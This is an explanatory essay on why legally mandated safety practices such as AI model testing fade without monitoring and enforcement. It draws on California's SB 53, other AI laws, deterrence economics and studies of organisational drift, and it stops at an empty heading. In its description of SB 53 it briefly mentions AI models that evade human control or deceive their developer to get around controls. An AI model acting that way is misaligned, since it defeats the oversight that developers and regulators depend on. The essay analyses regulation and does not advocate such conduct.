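# Why mandated safety practices erode without monitoring and enforcement

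## What is a mandated safety practice, and when has it eroded?

A mandated safety practice is a precaution that a law requires someone to take, such as washing hands between patients or testing an AI model before its release. Whether people comply, and whether they still comply five years later, depends on whether anyone checks and on what happens to those who don't comply. If nobody checks, a practice can fade while the law stays unchanged, and outsiders will struggle to notice.

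California has given AI developers a duty of this kind. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gives the effective date as 1 January 2026. The statute defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The framework sets out how the developer will assess and limit catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological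 or nuclear weapon, evades human control, or commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight.

Four things connect that duty to what happens inside a company: the practice, the record of it, the check on the record, and the consequence of failing the check.

### From practice to consequence

A developer might promise in its framework to test every new model before release for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold the model back if the result crosses a set line. The practice is the work people do to keep that promise. Specialists run the tests, and a manager with the authority to delay a launch reads the results before deciding whether to go ahead.

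SB 53 largely lets the company decide what this work involves. The framework must cover ten topics, including risk thresholds, mitigations, the security of unreleased models and the use of outside assessors. But according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, and developers need only explain whether and how they manage the risks. Two companies can therefore both obey the law with tests of very different rigour. A mandate, unlike a voluntary commitment, is a legal duty to follow a stated practice. This one is unusual because the developer writes the practice it must follow. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, but since January 2026 a large developer that violates its own framework also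 breaks the law.

A large frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps taken under the framework. The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided it keeps the unredacted information for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies.

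Paper compliance means that records or publications satisfy the rule while the practice itself is missing or partial. In the invented case, the team runs a quarter of the planned biological tests the night before launch, and the report truthfully states that the developer assessed the model for biological risk. An outright lie would be a separate violation, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. A thin but accurate summary is much harder to challenge, and the act exempts statements the developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

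Finding the missing three quarters requires monitoring, which means gathering evidence of whether the practice is being followed. California's SB 53 provides for little monitoring. It doesn't require any official to inspect a developer's testing or to compare a framework with what the company did. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports of critical safety incidents, but a skipped test that hurts nobody doesn't count as one. Three of the statute's four kinds of incident involve actual death, injury or other harm, and the fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to meet opponents' objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

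SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that the developer has violated the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. An earlier draft also protected contractors, but the final act does not.

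These provisions support only the checking part of local enforcement. Local enforcement is checking and sanctioning by people close to the practice, such as co-users, colleagues or on-site staff. The employees can check and report, but the act gives them no power to sanction. A safety team that delays a launch by refusing to sign off is both checking and sanctioning, and its power to delay the launch comes from the company's internal rules.

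The last link is enforcement, which means imposing consequences for a violation that monitoring has found. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and the share is smaller for larger companies. The law expressly penalizes a company for failing to comply with its own framework, as well as for missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents.

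SB 53 still requires a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less to publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. But it has no stated penalty for failing to do so, because its penalty clause names only large frontier developers. Other Californian law may apply to the smaller company.

The hypothetical developer may still run its tests. Even when no inspection is expected, an evaluator may run the full set because she fears an accident, out of professional habit, or because she thinks California has the right to require it. Legitimacy is the belief, among people bound by a rule, that its maker has the right to their obedience. Lobbying positions are a poor guide to that belief. Anthropic supported SB 53 and the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, opposed it, but a company can oppose a bill and still accept the legislature's right to pass it, or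 support a bill because it requires little.

### The same chain in other laws

New York and Illinois copied most of California's wording but changed the oversight. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services to receive reports. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that the office can also make rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, adds a yearly independent audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the other two states.

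The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that carry what the act calls systemic risk. New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that employers use to make decisions about candidates and staff. It doesn't address catastrophic risk, but it is included here because it has been in force longest. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, describes the duty in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The website intro.nyc reproduces the law's text, and the city code from American Legal Publishing (2021) gives the penalties and effective date.

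As of October 2026 the five laws stand as follows.

| Law | Who must do what | Who checks | Since when | Maximum penalty | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers publish a safety framework and comply with it. All frontier developers publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. | The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty. | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | California Legislature |
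| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers document their models, summarise the training content and keep a copyright policy. Where a model carries systemic risk, they also evaluate it, mitigate the risks and report serious incidents. | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties from 2 August 2025; powers to enforce them from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Regulation 2024/1689, Articles 53, 55 and 101 |
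| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers publish a framework, comply with it and file a disclosure statement. All frontier developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. | The new office reviews incident reports and can fine for missing or false disclosure statements. The Attorney General sues over the rest. | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | New York State Senate |
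| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers file a disclosure statement, publish a framework, comply with it and hire an independent auditor every year. | The auditor; the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General review incident reports. Only the Attorney General can sue over the framework and audit. | Disclosure statement from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Illinois General Assembly |
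| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies use automated tools for employment decisions only after a bias audit and with notice to those affected. | The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | 1 January 2023 | $500 for a first violation, $1,500 for each later one | American Legal Publishing |

So far, only California, the EU and New York City have duties in force. The EU's duties applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaching them.

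The penalty figures are not directly comparable because the laws calculate penalties differently. Under Local Law 144, each day an employer uses a tool in violation of the law is a separate violation, so one unaudited tool in daily use could cost up to $546,500 in its first year. SB 53 has a far larger cap but does not define what counts as one violation. A court would have to decide whether releasing a model without a promised test is one violation or one for each day the model stays on the market, which could change the maximum several hundredfold. The EU ceiling is the only one of the five that rises with the size of the company.

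### Four outcomes that look alike

A mandated safety practice has eroded, in the strict sense, when people adopted it in earnest and then carried it out less and less fully while the duty remained in law. People who complain that a safety rule "isn't working" may be describing erosion or one of three other situations: those bound by the rule never took up the practice, they took it up only on paper, or the lawmaker weakened the rule and they are correctly following the new version. All four leave the mandate without its intended effect, but they have different explanations. For example, a company that never realised the law applied to it lacked information, which doesn't explain why a team that once tested carefully has stopped.

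Non-adoption should be the easiest to detect, because anyone can check online whether a company has published a framework, but outsiders may not know which companies are required to have one. California's SB 53 covers companies based on their training computation and revenue, and a private company can keep both figures to itself. The act doesn't provide for a public list of covered developers, though it requires the Department of Technology to consider, in a yearly review first due by 1 January 2027, whether outsiders can verify who falls under the definitions. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement and the responsible agency to publish the names of those that have filed. A company that never files will be missing from the list, but competitors and journalists can at least check who is on it.

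Detecting paper compliance requires evidence from inside the company, because paper compliance consists of producing good-looking reports. The useful evidence is what the work itself leaves behind, such as time-stamped logs of test runs, the computing bill for an evaluation, messages in which someone asks for two more weeks, and the recollections of people who were involved. An investigator who had this evidence for a single release could tell whether the testing behind it was real. In Illinois, an auditor will have access from 2028 to the material reasonably necessary for the audit. In California, the evidence is most likely to come from an employee who speaks up.

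Erosion is the hardest of the four to establish because a single observation can't reveal it. If an investigator finds hollow testing in 2029, the testing may have been hollow from the start or may have become hollow over time. Telling which happened takes at least two measurements of the same practice, made years apart using the same method, with the earlier one showing that the practice was once real. For the invented developer, an investigator might track the share of planned biological tests completed before each release, or the number of days between the end of testing and the launch.

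Even a good data series can mislead researchers about whether a practice has eroded. Suppose four developers complete 90 per cent of their planned tests, and then two newcomers join the industry and complete 30 per cent of theirs. The industry average drops from 90 to 70 per cent although no company has changed its behaviour. The drop reflects weak adoption by the newcomers, but on a chart of the average it would look like erosion. Changes in record-keeping can mislead in the other direction, because a company that starts logging its tests properly may appear to test more when it is only recording more of them. Both problems go away if researchers follow the same companies over time and measure the practice independently of the companies' own records.

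California's official reporting will not supply such a series. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report every year on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for disclosures by employees. Both reports will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers will not be able to track one company from year to year, and neither agency has to measure how fully developers carry out their frameworks. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Under the current rules, testing at a Californian developer could decline gradually for years without the decline appearing in any document the state must publish.

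Lawful weakening, by contrast, is on the public record. New York's RAISE Act became law with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) adds that text similar to California's replaced much of the original. These changes came before any developer had to comply, so no practice can have eroded. SB 53's audit requirement was dropped before the bill became law, so there was no mandate to weaken.

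A developer can also lower the standard it must meet. Under SB 53 it may modify its own framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The new version must still address the ten topics, but the act doesn't require it to be as strict as the old one. The invented developer could remove its promise to hold back risky models, explain why, and from then on comply fully while doing less. If an investigator compares a 2028 release with the 2026 framework and finds half the tests missing, she therefore can't yet conclude that there was a violation or erosion. She first needs every version of the framework in between, with its date.

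## Why does a rule that nobody checks stop deterring?

A developer that once ran every test it promised might stop because testing costs money and nobody has ever fined it. Economists have a standard way to predict when this will happen. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974, reprinted from a 1968 essay) argued that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders can have ordinary motives and differ from other people only in what they stand to gain and lose.

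### The break-even probability

Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, a survey of research on environmental enforcement, applies the argument to a firm that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, so that a one-in-five chance of losing $1 million is as bad as losing $200,000 for certain. Complying costs the firm c. If it violates the rule instead, it pays a penalty F with probability p, the chance that someone catches and punishes it. On average a violation therefore costs p × F, the expected penalty, and the firm complies when

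c ≤ p × F.

Dividing both sides by F gives p ≥ c/F. The ratio c/F is the break-even probability, the lowest chance of punishment at which complying costs no more than the expected penalty. If nobody checks or complains, p is zero, and so is the expected penalty, however large the fine.

Suppose the invented developer's biological tests cost $200,000, and a court would treat a release without them as a single violation of California's SB 53 and impose the full $1 million fine. The break-even probability of punishment is then 0.2. Under the $10 million cap in an earlier version of the bill, it would have been 0.02. By lowering the cap, legislators raised the chance of detection needed to deter this firm tenfold, but they added no inspections to help achieve it. The cost of complying, c, may also be far higher than the testing bill, because it includes everything the company gives up. If the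 tests delay a launch and the delay costs $5 million, c/F is 5.2. Because this is greater than 1, the firm would lose less money by skipping the tests even if punishment were certain.

A government can raise the expected penalty by catching more offenders or by raising the fine, and raising the fine looks cheaper because it requires no inspectors. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can halve the probability of punishment and double the fine without losing deterrence, and it saves on policing. But a firm can't pay more than it owns, as Heyes points out, and he considers this especially worrying where harm is rare but catastrophic. Inspectors also make mistakes, so very large fines would fall on some firms that had complied. Becker noted that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very large. He also cited studies of seven felonies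 in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the size of the punishment, though companies may not respond the same way.

Most firms can also comply in part. The invented team ran a quarter of its planned tests, and a firm that weighs only money would keep cutting tests until dropping one more saved less than it added to the expected penalty. Heyes points out that once a firm has decided to violate a rule, the size of the violation depends on how steeply the penalty rises as the violation grows, not on how large the penalty is. If a court would already impose the maximum penalty for missing half the tests, the firm has no financial reason to run the remaining half.

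### How compliance fades

The theory so far doesn't explain erosion. With the same c, p and F, a firm makes the same choice every year. A firm that knew from the start that nobody would inspect it would never run the tests, which is non-adoption rather than erosion. For compliance to erode, the firm must start out not knowing p and learn it from experience.

This illustration uses invented numbers. The firm's belief about the chance of an inspection in any one period is a Beta(2,3) distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a probability. The firm reasons as if it had already watched five periods and seen an inspection in two of them, so its estimate starts at 2/5, or 0.4. Each period without an inspection adds one to the number of periods watched but nothing to the number of inspections, so after n such periods the estimate is 2/(5+n). The break-even probability is 0.2,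 as in the example above, and an inspection always detects a violation and leads to the penalty.

| Periods elapsed | Estimate with no inspections | Estimate with one inspection, in period 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.18 (compliance lapses) | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 11 | 0.13 | 0.19 (compliance lapses) |

After five quiet periods the estimate is 2/10, the break-even value, and the firm still complies. After the sixth it falls to 2/11 and the firm stops. If a period is three months, the practice has lasted a year and a half. The law, the fine and the cost of testing have not changed in that time.

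An inspection in period 4 raises the estimate to 3/9. The estimate then declines as 3/(5 + n), where n is the number of periods elapsed, and drops below 0.2 after period 11. Each inspection in this model adds F/c periods of compliance, which is five here, so a regulator who wants compliance to last must inspect the firm in at least one period out of five on average.

Doubling the fine halves the break-even probability to 0.1, which delays the lapse until after the sixteenth quiet period but doesn't prevent it. If inspections are careless and find only half of all violations, the firm needs to expect an inspection with a probability of at least 0.4 to keep complying. Its estimate starts at exactly 0.4, so it stops complying after one quiet period. Firms can also try to make inspections less effective. Heyes describes American plants that prepared spotless "sanitized areas" for inspectors to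 see. His modelling led him to recommend less frequent but more detailed inspections.

The firm learns more slowly when its first estimate is based on more experience. A firm that starts from 20 inspections in 50 periods also has an estimate of 0.4, but it would not lapse until after the 51st quiet period. Companies that have dealt with an inspectorate for decades should therefore take a long time to conclude that inspections have stopped. SB 53 is too new for developers to have that experience, so their first impressions of how California enforces it may change quickly.

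The model leaves out a good deal. Its firm learns only from its own inspections, whereas a real company could also revise its estimate as soon as it heard about a rival's fine or a cut in the agency's budget. The firm gives no weight to accidents the tests might prevent. It can resume testing at the old cost, although a real company that had disbanded its testing team would have to hire a new one. It also files no reports, whereas Californian officials depend heavily on developers to report their own incidents. Self-reporting complicates the usual advice to raise fines. Heyes cites work by Livernois and McKenna in which higher penalties can increase pollution, because they give firms a reason to report less honestly.

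### Why do so many firms comply anyway?

If firms behaved like this, they should widely ignore rules with few inspections and small fines, but they apparently follow many of them. The best-known evidence comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). As Heyes and Rickman (1999) summarise it in *Regulatory dealing*, the EPA rarely pursues violators it observes, and the penalty a pursued violator can expect is small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms comply a significant part of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who described it in 1988.

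Several explanations still assume that the firm is selfish. It may overestimate its chance of being caught, although Heyes found no good survey evidence that firms do. The learning model suggests that a firm would correct this mistake after enough years without enforcement. The fine may also be only a small part of the total penalty. Heyes cites an estimate by Badrinath and Bolster that damage to reputation makes up 86 per cent of the cost of an environmental prosecution in the United States. Bad publicity could also easily cost an AI developer with revenue of many billions more than $1 million. But customers and investors can only react to a violation they hear about, so the loss of reputation also has to be multiplied by p. Without monitoring, it deters little more than the fine does.

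Heyes and Rickman propose that the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere, for example at another plant owned by the same firm. A researcher who studied only the second plant would see the firm complying for no apparent reason.

Some companies may also comply because they think it is right. Heyes doubts that this explains much, since a firm that gives up profit should lose ground to one that doesn't. Shimshack and Ward's findings partly support him. In an industry where compliance was already high, fines led plants that were well within their limits to cut their discharges further, so at least some of what looked like conscience was a response to ordinary incentives.

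### Harrington's two groups

Harrington's explanation relies on the regulator remembering what each firm did. Cason and Gangadharan describe his model and report a laboratory test of it in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (2006).

The regulator sorts firms into two groups. Firms in the light group face rare inspections and small fines, while firms in the target group face more frequent inspections and larger fines. If inspectors catch a firm violating in the light group, the regulator moves it to the target group. If they find a firm in the target group complying, the regulator returns it to the light group with a fixed probability. A firm that inspectors catch violating in the target group pays the larger fine and stays there.

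In one version of the experiment, complying cost 200 experimental dollars per period. The light group faced a 20 per cent chance of inspection and a fine of 50, for an expected penalty of 10. The target group faced a 50 per cent chance and a fine of 300, for an expected penalty of 150. Both penalties were less than the cost of complying, so a firm that considered only the current period would never comply.

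A firm that looks ahead has four possible strategies. The table gives the total expected cost of each under the model, assuming that a cost one period ahead counts for 90 per cent of the same cost today and that a firm found complying in the target group has a 90 per cent chance of returning to the light group.

| Strategy | Total cost starting in the light group | Total cost starting in the target group |
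|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Comply in the light group, violate in the target group | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Violate in the light group, comply in the target group | 599 | 877 |
| Never comply | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The cheapest strategy is to violate in the light group and comply in the target group. Complying in the target group costs 50 more per period than the expected fine, but it gives the firm a 45 per cent chance each period of returning to the light group, where a violation costs only 10 on average. The regulator therefore gets compliance from firms that the fine alone would not deter, an effect Harrington calls leverage. The effect depends on a realistic chance of returning to the light group. If the chance of return after a clean inspection drops from 90 to 10 per cent, complying in the target group costs 1,737 in total, compared with 1,500 for never complying, so the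 firm stops complying.

Leverage produces only partial compliance. A firm that follows the cheapest strategy spends about 69 per cent of its time in the light group, where it has a good record but violates the rule throughout, and complies for the remaining 31 per cent. In this model, firms with very low compliance costs always comply, and those with very high costs never do.

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students at Purdue University make these choices for money. With the costs and probabilities in the table, the students complied 11 per cent of the time in the light group and 63 per cent in the target group, where the theory predicts zero and 100. Across the whole experiment, violations became more common as they became more profitable, but the students didn't switch all at once at the break-even point. A statistical model in which people make fewer mistakes when mistakes lose them more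 money fitted the choices, and the researchers rejected aversion to risk as the main explanation. If managers behave like these students, testing at the learning firm above would erode gradually, with the firm skipping a few more tests each quiet period rather than abandoning them all after the sixth.

Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results depend heavily on his assumptions that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. The results may not hold in a more general model. Harrington's model explains how a regulator can get by with few inspections, but some are still necessary. If the regulator never inspects the light group, no firm ever leaves it, and every firm there can violate the rule indefinitely without penalty.

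### Is the puzzle real?

Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms’ Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, doubted that firms' compliance under weak enforcement was much of a puzzle. Their Norwegian enforcement data seemed at first to repeat the American pattern. Inspectors visited firms less than once a year and the authorities seldom fined the violators they detected, yet serious violations were relatively rare. This seemed less puzzling once Nyborg and Telle separated minor violations from serious ones. The authorities were lax about minor violations, which were common. Serious violations were less common, and firms that committed them faced a credible threat of harsh punishment. Simple deterrence theory predicts both results.

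Pooling minor and serious violations can hide how often serious ones are punished. Suppose inspectors record 100 violations, of which 95 are minor and go unpunished, and five are serious, of which four lead to heavy fines. A researcher who pools them will report that 4 per cent of violations lead to fines. If the researcher then measures compliance by the absence of serious violations, firms will seem to comply despite little risk of a fine. But a firm considering a serious violation faces an 80 per cent chance of a heavy fine once inspectors find it.

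In *A dissolving paradox*, the working-paper version, Nyborg and Telle allowed that their finding may apply only to Norway. They also argued that the paradox, that firms comply more than the theory predicts, had not been well documented anywhere, and they advised scepticism about it. Averages can also hide differences between types of requirement. In *The threat of regulatory environmental inspection*, Telle noted that Norwegian inspectors check both emission caps and what he calls institutional requirements but seem to stress the latter, so firms may have less reason to respect the caps.

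Official compliance rates can overstate how many firms comply. Heyes explains that when an agency says 70 per cent of firms comply, it means that it has not established a violation at 70 per cent of them. He cites a 1979 study by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, in which only 3 per cent of the pollution sources that the EPA had listed as compliant with air standards actually complied. If an agency inspects less, it will find fewer violations, so its published compliance rate is likely to rise even if fewer firms comply.

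The Norwegian evidence makes the simple theory harder to dismiss, though it doesn't rule out leverage, reputation or conscience. It is also a reason to check what happens to the worst offenders before concluding that a lightly enforced rule works by itself. The penalty cap in SB 53 may be too low to allow harsh punishment for such offenders.

### When a weak standard lowers safety

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) showed with a game-theoretic model that a weak safety rule can leave a product less safe than no rule at all, rather than simply leaving firms' behavior unchanged.

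Their model has a regulator and two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share the revenue. The generalist brings the technology up to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise that level but not lower it. Revenue grows in proportion to the final level of safety, while each company's costs grow with the square of the safety it adds, so each improvement costs more than the last.

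In the researchers' numerical example, the final level of safety without regulation is 0.50. If the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, the final level drops to 0.49, although the specialist was already exceeding that. Under their formulas, if the two companies split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 without a rule. With the rule, the generalist can stop contributing, because it knows that the specialist must still reach 0.49 and will just break even by doing so. The generalist loses a little revenue but saves its entire safety budget, so its profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, while the specialist's profit falls almost to zero.

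Laufer and colleagues proved that this happens for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, if the minimum is just below the safety level they would have reached without it. A minimum at or above that level can't backfire. Minimums for both companies can leave everyone better off. In the same example, requiring 0.5 from the generalist and a final level of 1 from the specialist doubles safety and raises both profits. Each company would have agreed to do the extra work in return for the other's, but neither could trust the other to deliver, and the rule requires both to do it. The result is a warning for lawmakers who regulate only the companies that adapt or apply AI. It doesn't predict that SB 53 will backfire, because SB 53 places its duties on the companies that train frontier models, which are the generalists in this model.

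The result concerns weak standards rather than weak enforcement, since Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties and full compliance. The generalist can stop investing only because it is sure that the specialist will obey. If both companies knew that nobody would enforce the minimum of 0.49, the generalist would gain nothing by relying on it, and safety would return to 0.50. But the specialist might notice first that nobody checks, a case the researchers did not study. If the generalist still trusted the rule and contributed nothing, the specialist would add only the 0.25 that pays for itself, leaving final safety at half its level before the rule existed.

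## How does practice slip in organisations that mean to comply?

The firm in the learning model stopped testing once it calculated that testing was no longer worthwhile. Safety practices also fade in organisations where nobody makes that calculation, staff believe in the rule, and managers would be alarmed to hear that people had stopped following it. Safety researchers call this drift, a gradual departure from a required practice through small steps that each seem reasonable.

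### How work moves towards the limit of safety

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on decades of research into industrial hazards at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory to describe how drift happens. He first observed that in practice nobody follows instructions to the letter. Even operators of nuclear power stations modify their instructions, often for sensible reasons, and civil servants can go on strike by following every rule exactly. Whoever writes a procedure pictures one task at a time, but the person carrying it out usually has several on hand and must decide how and when to fit each one in.

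People can do most jobs in many ways, as long as the workload stays bearable, the business survives and nothing goes badly wrong. They constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules. But workers tend to keep the variations that take less effort, and managers encourage the ones that cost less. Because care takes effort and money, both tendencies move the work towards the point where it stops being safe.

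At the hypothetical AI developer, an evaluator might reuse the previous model's test questions to save a week. A manager might ask for preliminary results on Tuesday instead of final results on Friday, and the launch meeting would then go ahead without the final results. Both would have good reasons, and neither would think they were breaking the company's framework.

Drift of this kind is hard to notice because engineers protect hazardous systems with several defences, and an accident happens only if all of them fail. When one defence lapses, the others still hold, so the person who took the shortcut sees no harm and has little reason to stop. People in other departments may be taking shortcuts with their own defences, without knowing about each other's.

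Suppose, for illustration, that a system has four independent defences, each of which fails one time in ten, and that an accident happens only when all four fail together. That would be once in 10,000 operations. If each department lets its own failure rate rise to three in ten, an accident happens about once in 123 operations. It has become 81 times as likely, but each department could know at most that its own defence fails three times as often. At ten operations a year, the organisation would still wait about 12 years on average for an accident, and its record would show none until then.

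Rasmussen's main example was the ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. He traced the accident to decisions by people in different departments and companies, who had added equipment to the ship, overloaded trucks, accepted too many passengers, moved the ferry to a different route and put the crew under time pressure. Each was trying to save money or time in their own area, and none could see the whole operation. He argued that, in such a situation, preventing the final mistake would only delay the accident until some other ordinary variation triggered it.

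Rasmussen was sceptical of two obvious remedies. If a company widens its safety margin, people tend to adapt and use it up. A campaign for "safety culture" counters cost pressure only while the campaign is running. He preferred to show people exactly where safe operation ends and let them practise coping near that limit.

### When the standard moves too

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had objected to the launch the night before. A presidential commission and the press concluded that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly overridden them.

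The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed this. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she concluded from the documents that nobody had broken a rule or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. She told Times Higher Education that she too had at first thought she saw violations, but then found that the actions were "completely consistent with NASA rules".

NASA's safety standards slipped over years, through a process that Vaughan named the normalisation of deviance. In each cycle, engineers saw a sign of possible danger in the shuttle's joints, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When the next problem appeared, people compared it with what they had accepted the previous time. NASA's idea of acceptable performance therefore moved from a conservative standard in 1977 to a very risky one in 1986, without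 the organisation realising it.

The invented developer could shorten its testing this way. Suppose it spends 20 working days testing its first model, and its review board approves any schedule at most 10 per cent shorter than the previous model's. If every team uses the full allowance, the seventh model gets 10.6 days. The six approved cuts would nearly halve the testing time, even though the minutes would show that the board followed its procedure at every meeting.

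Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) describes practical drift, which begins when local changes to the rules work well. In 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The operation's planners had written rules for units that would have to coordinate closely. On most days the units hardly needed each other, so each adapted the rules to its own work, and the adaptations did no harm. But each unit still assumed that the others followed the original rules, and when the jets met the helicopters, the crews were on different radio frequencies.

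Hospital staff often know that they are departing from a rule. Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues (2006), in *Violations and migrations in health care*, define a violation as a deliberate deviation from standard procedure, though the motive need not be the kind of gain that economists model. In their account, staff at first work within the rules. Pressure to get through the work then leads them to adopt practices that the rules forbid but colleagues and managers tolerate. These deviations become routine, until people hardly notice them. The practice may then settle, move back towards the rule or go on to cause harm. The researchers thought that managers could not eliminate violations but could manage them by relaxing rules that staff can't work with, strengthening control by colleagues and restraining the few dangerous individuals.

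They also warned against treating a high number of violations as a sign of danger. Very safe systems have many rules that people can break, so violations there may even outnumber errors. A hospital that doubled its rules could record more violations even if nobody changed how they worked.

Before the harm occurred, an inspector who compared daily work with the rulebook would have caught the hospital shortcuts and the helicopter crews' radio habits, but might well have passed NASA, whose own procedures had approved the risk each time. Only a comparison with the 1977 standard would have shown how far the agency had departed from it. The accounts also differ over motive. Rasmussen made cost pressure central to his explanation, while Vaughan rejected the idea that managers had knowingly given way to it.

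### How much can a disaster prove?

Rasmussen relied heavily on evidence from accidents, including those at the chemical plants in Bhopal and Flixborough and the nuclear reactor at Chernobyl. He wrote that court reports showed organisations had moved systematically towards these accidents under pressure to cut costs. But he also wrote that people depart from the rules almost everywhere, which weakens the inference from drift to disaster. Suppose researchers found drift in 90 of 100 organisations that had a disaster, and in 85 of 100 similar ones that didn't. Finding drift would then hardly help predict a disaster, but a researcher who studied only disasters couldn't discover this, because they would have no figure for the other organisations.

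Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Someone who knows that the O-rings failed can pick out every memo about O-rings from thousands about other parts, many of which must also have worried somebody. Vaughan's work is less exposed to this problem than most because she spent about nine years on it, according to Davies's *Risk in the rules*, and followed decisions through documents written before anyone knew the outcome. Her work is good evidence that a standard can move without anyone deciding to lower it, but one case can't show how often that happens.

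NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the investigators' findings echoed those on Challenger, and a woman at a NASA lunch told Vaughan in tears, "I can't believe we did this again." The repetition makes it less likely that the first accident was a fluke, but it is not independent confirmation, because Vaughan sat on the Columbia investigation board and this case, too, came to attention through a disaster.

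*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned Rasmussen's description into equations and found in a computer simulation that the organisation drifted as he had said. This shows that his account is coherent. To find out whether real organisations behave this way, researchers need to study organisations they chose before anything went wrong.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* describes a study of more than 4,000 caregivers in 35 hospitals, with 13.7 million occasions on which they should have cleaned their hands. On entering a room, they did so 43 per cent of the time at the start of a 12-hour shift and 35 per cent at the end. The hospitals were not chosen because of an outbreak, and the decline is what one would expect if the effort of following a practice makes people follow it less. However, the study measured change over hours rather than years, and a tired nurse can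 recover by the next day.

### A policy apart from the work

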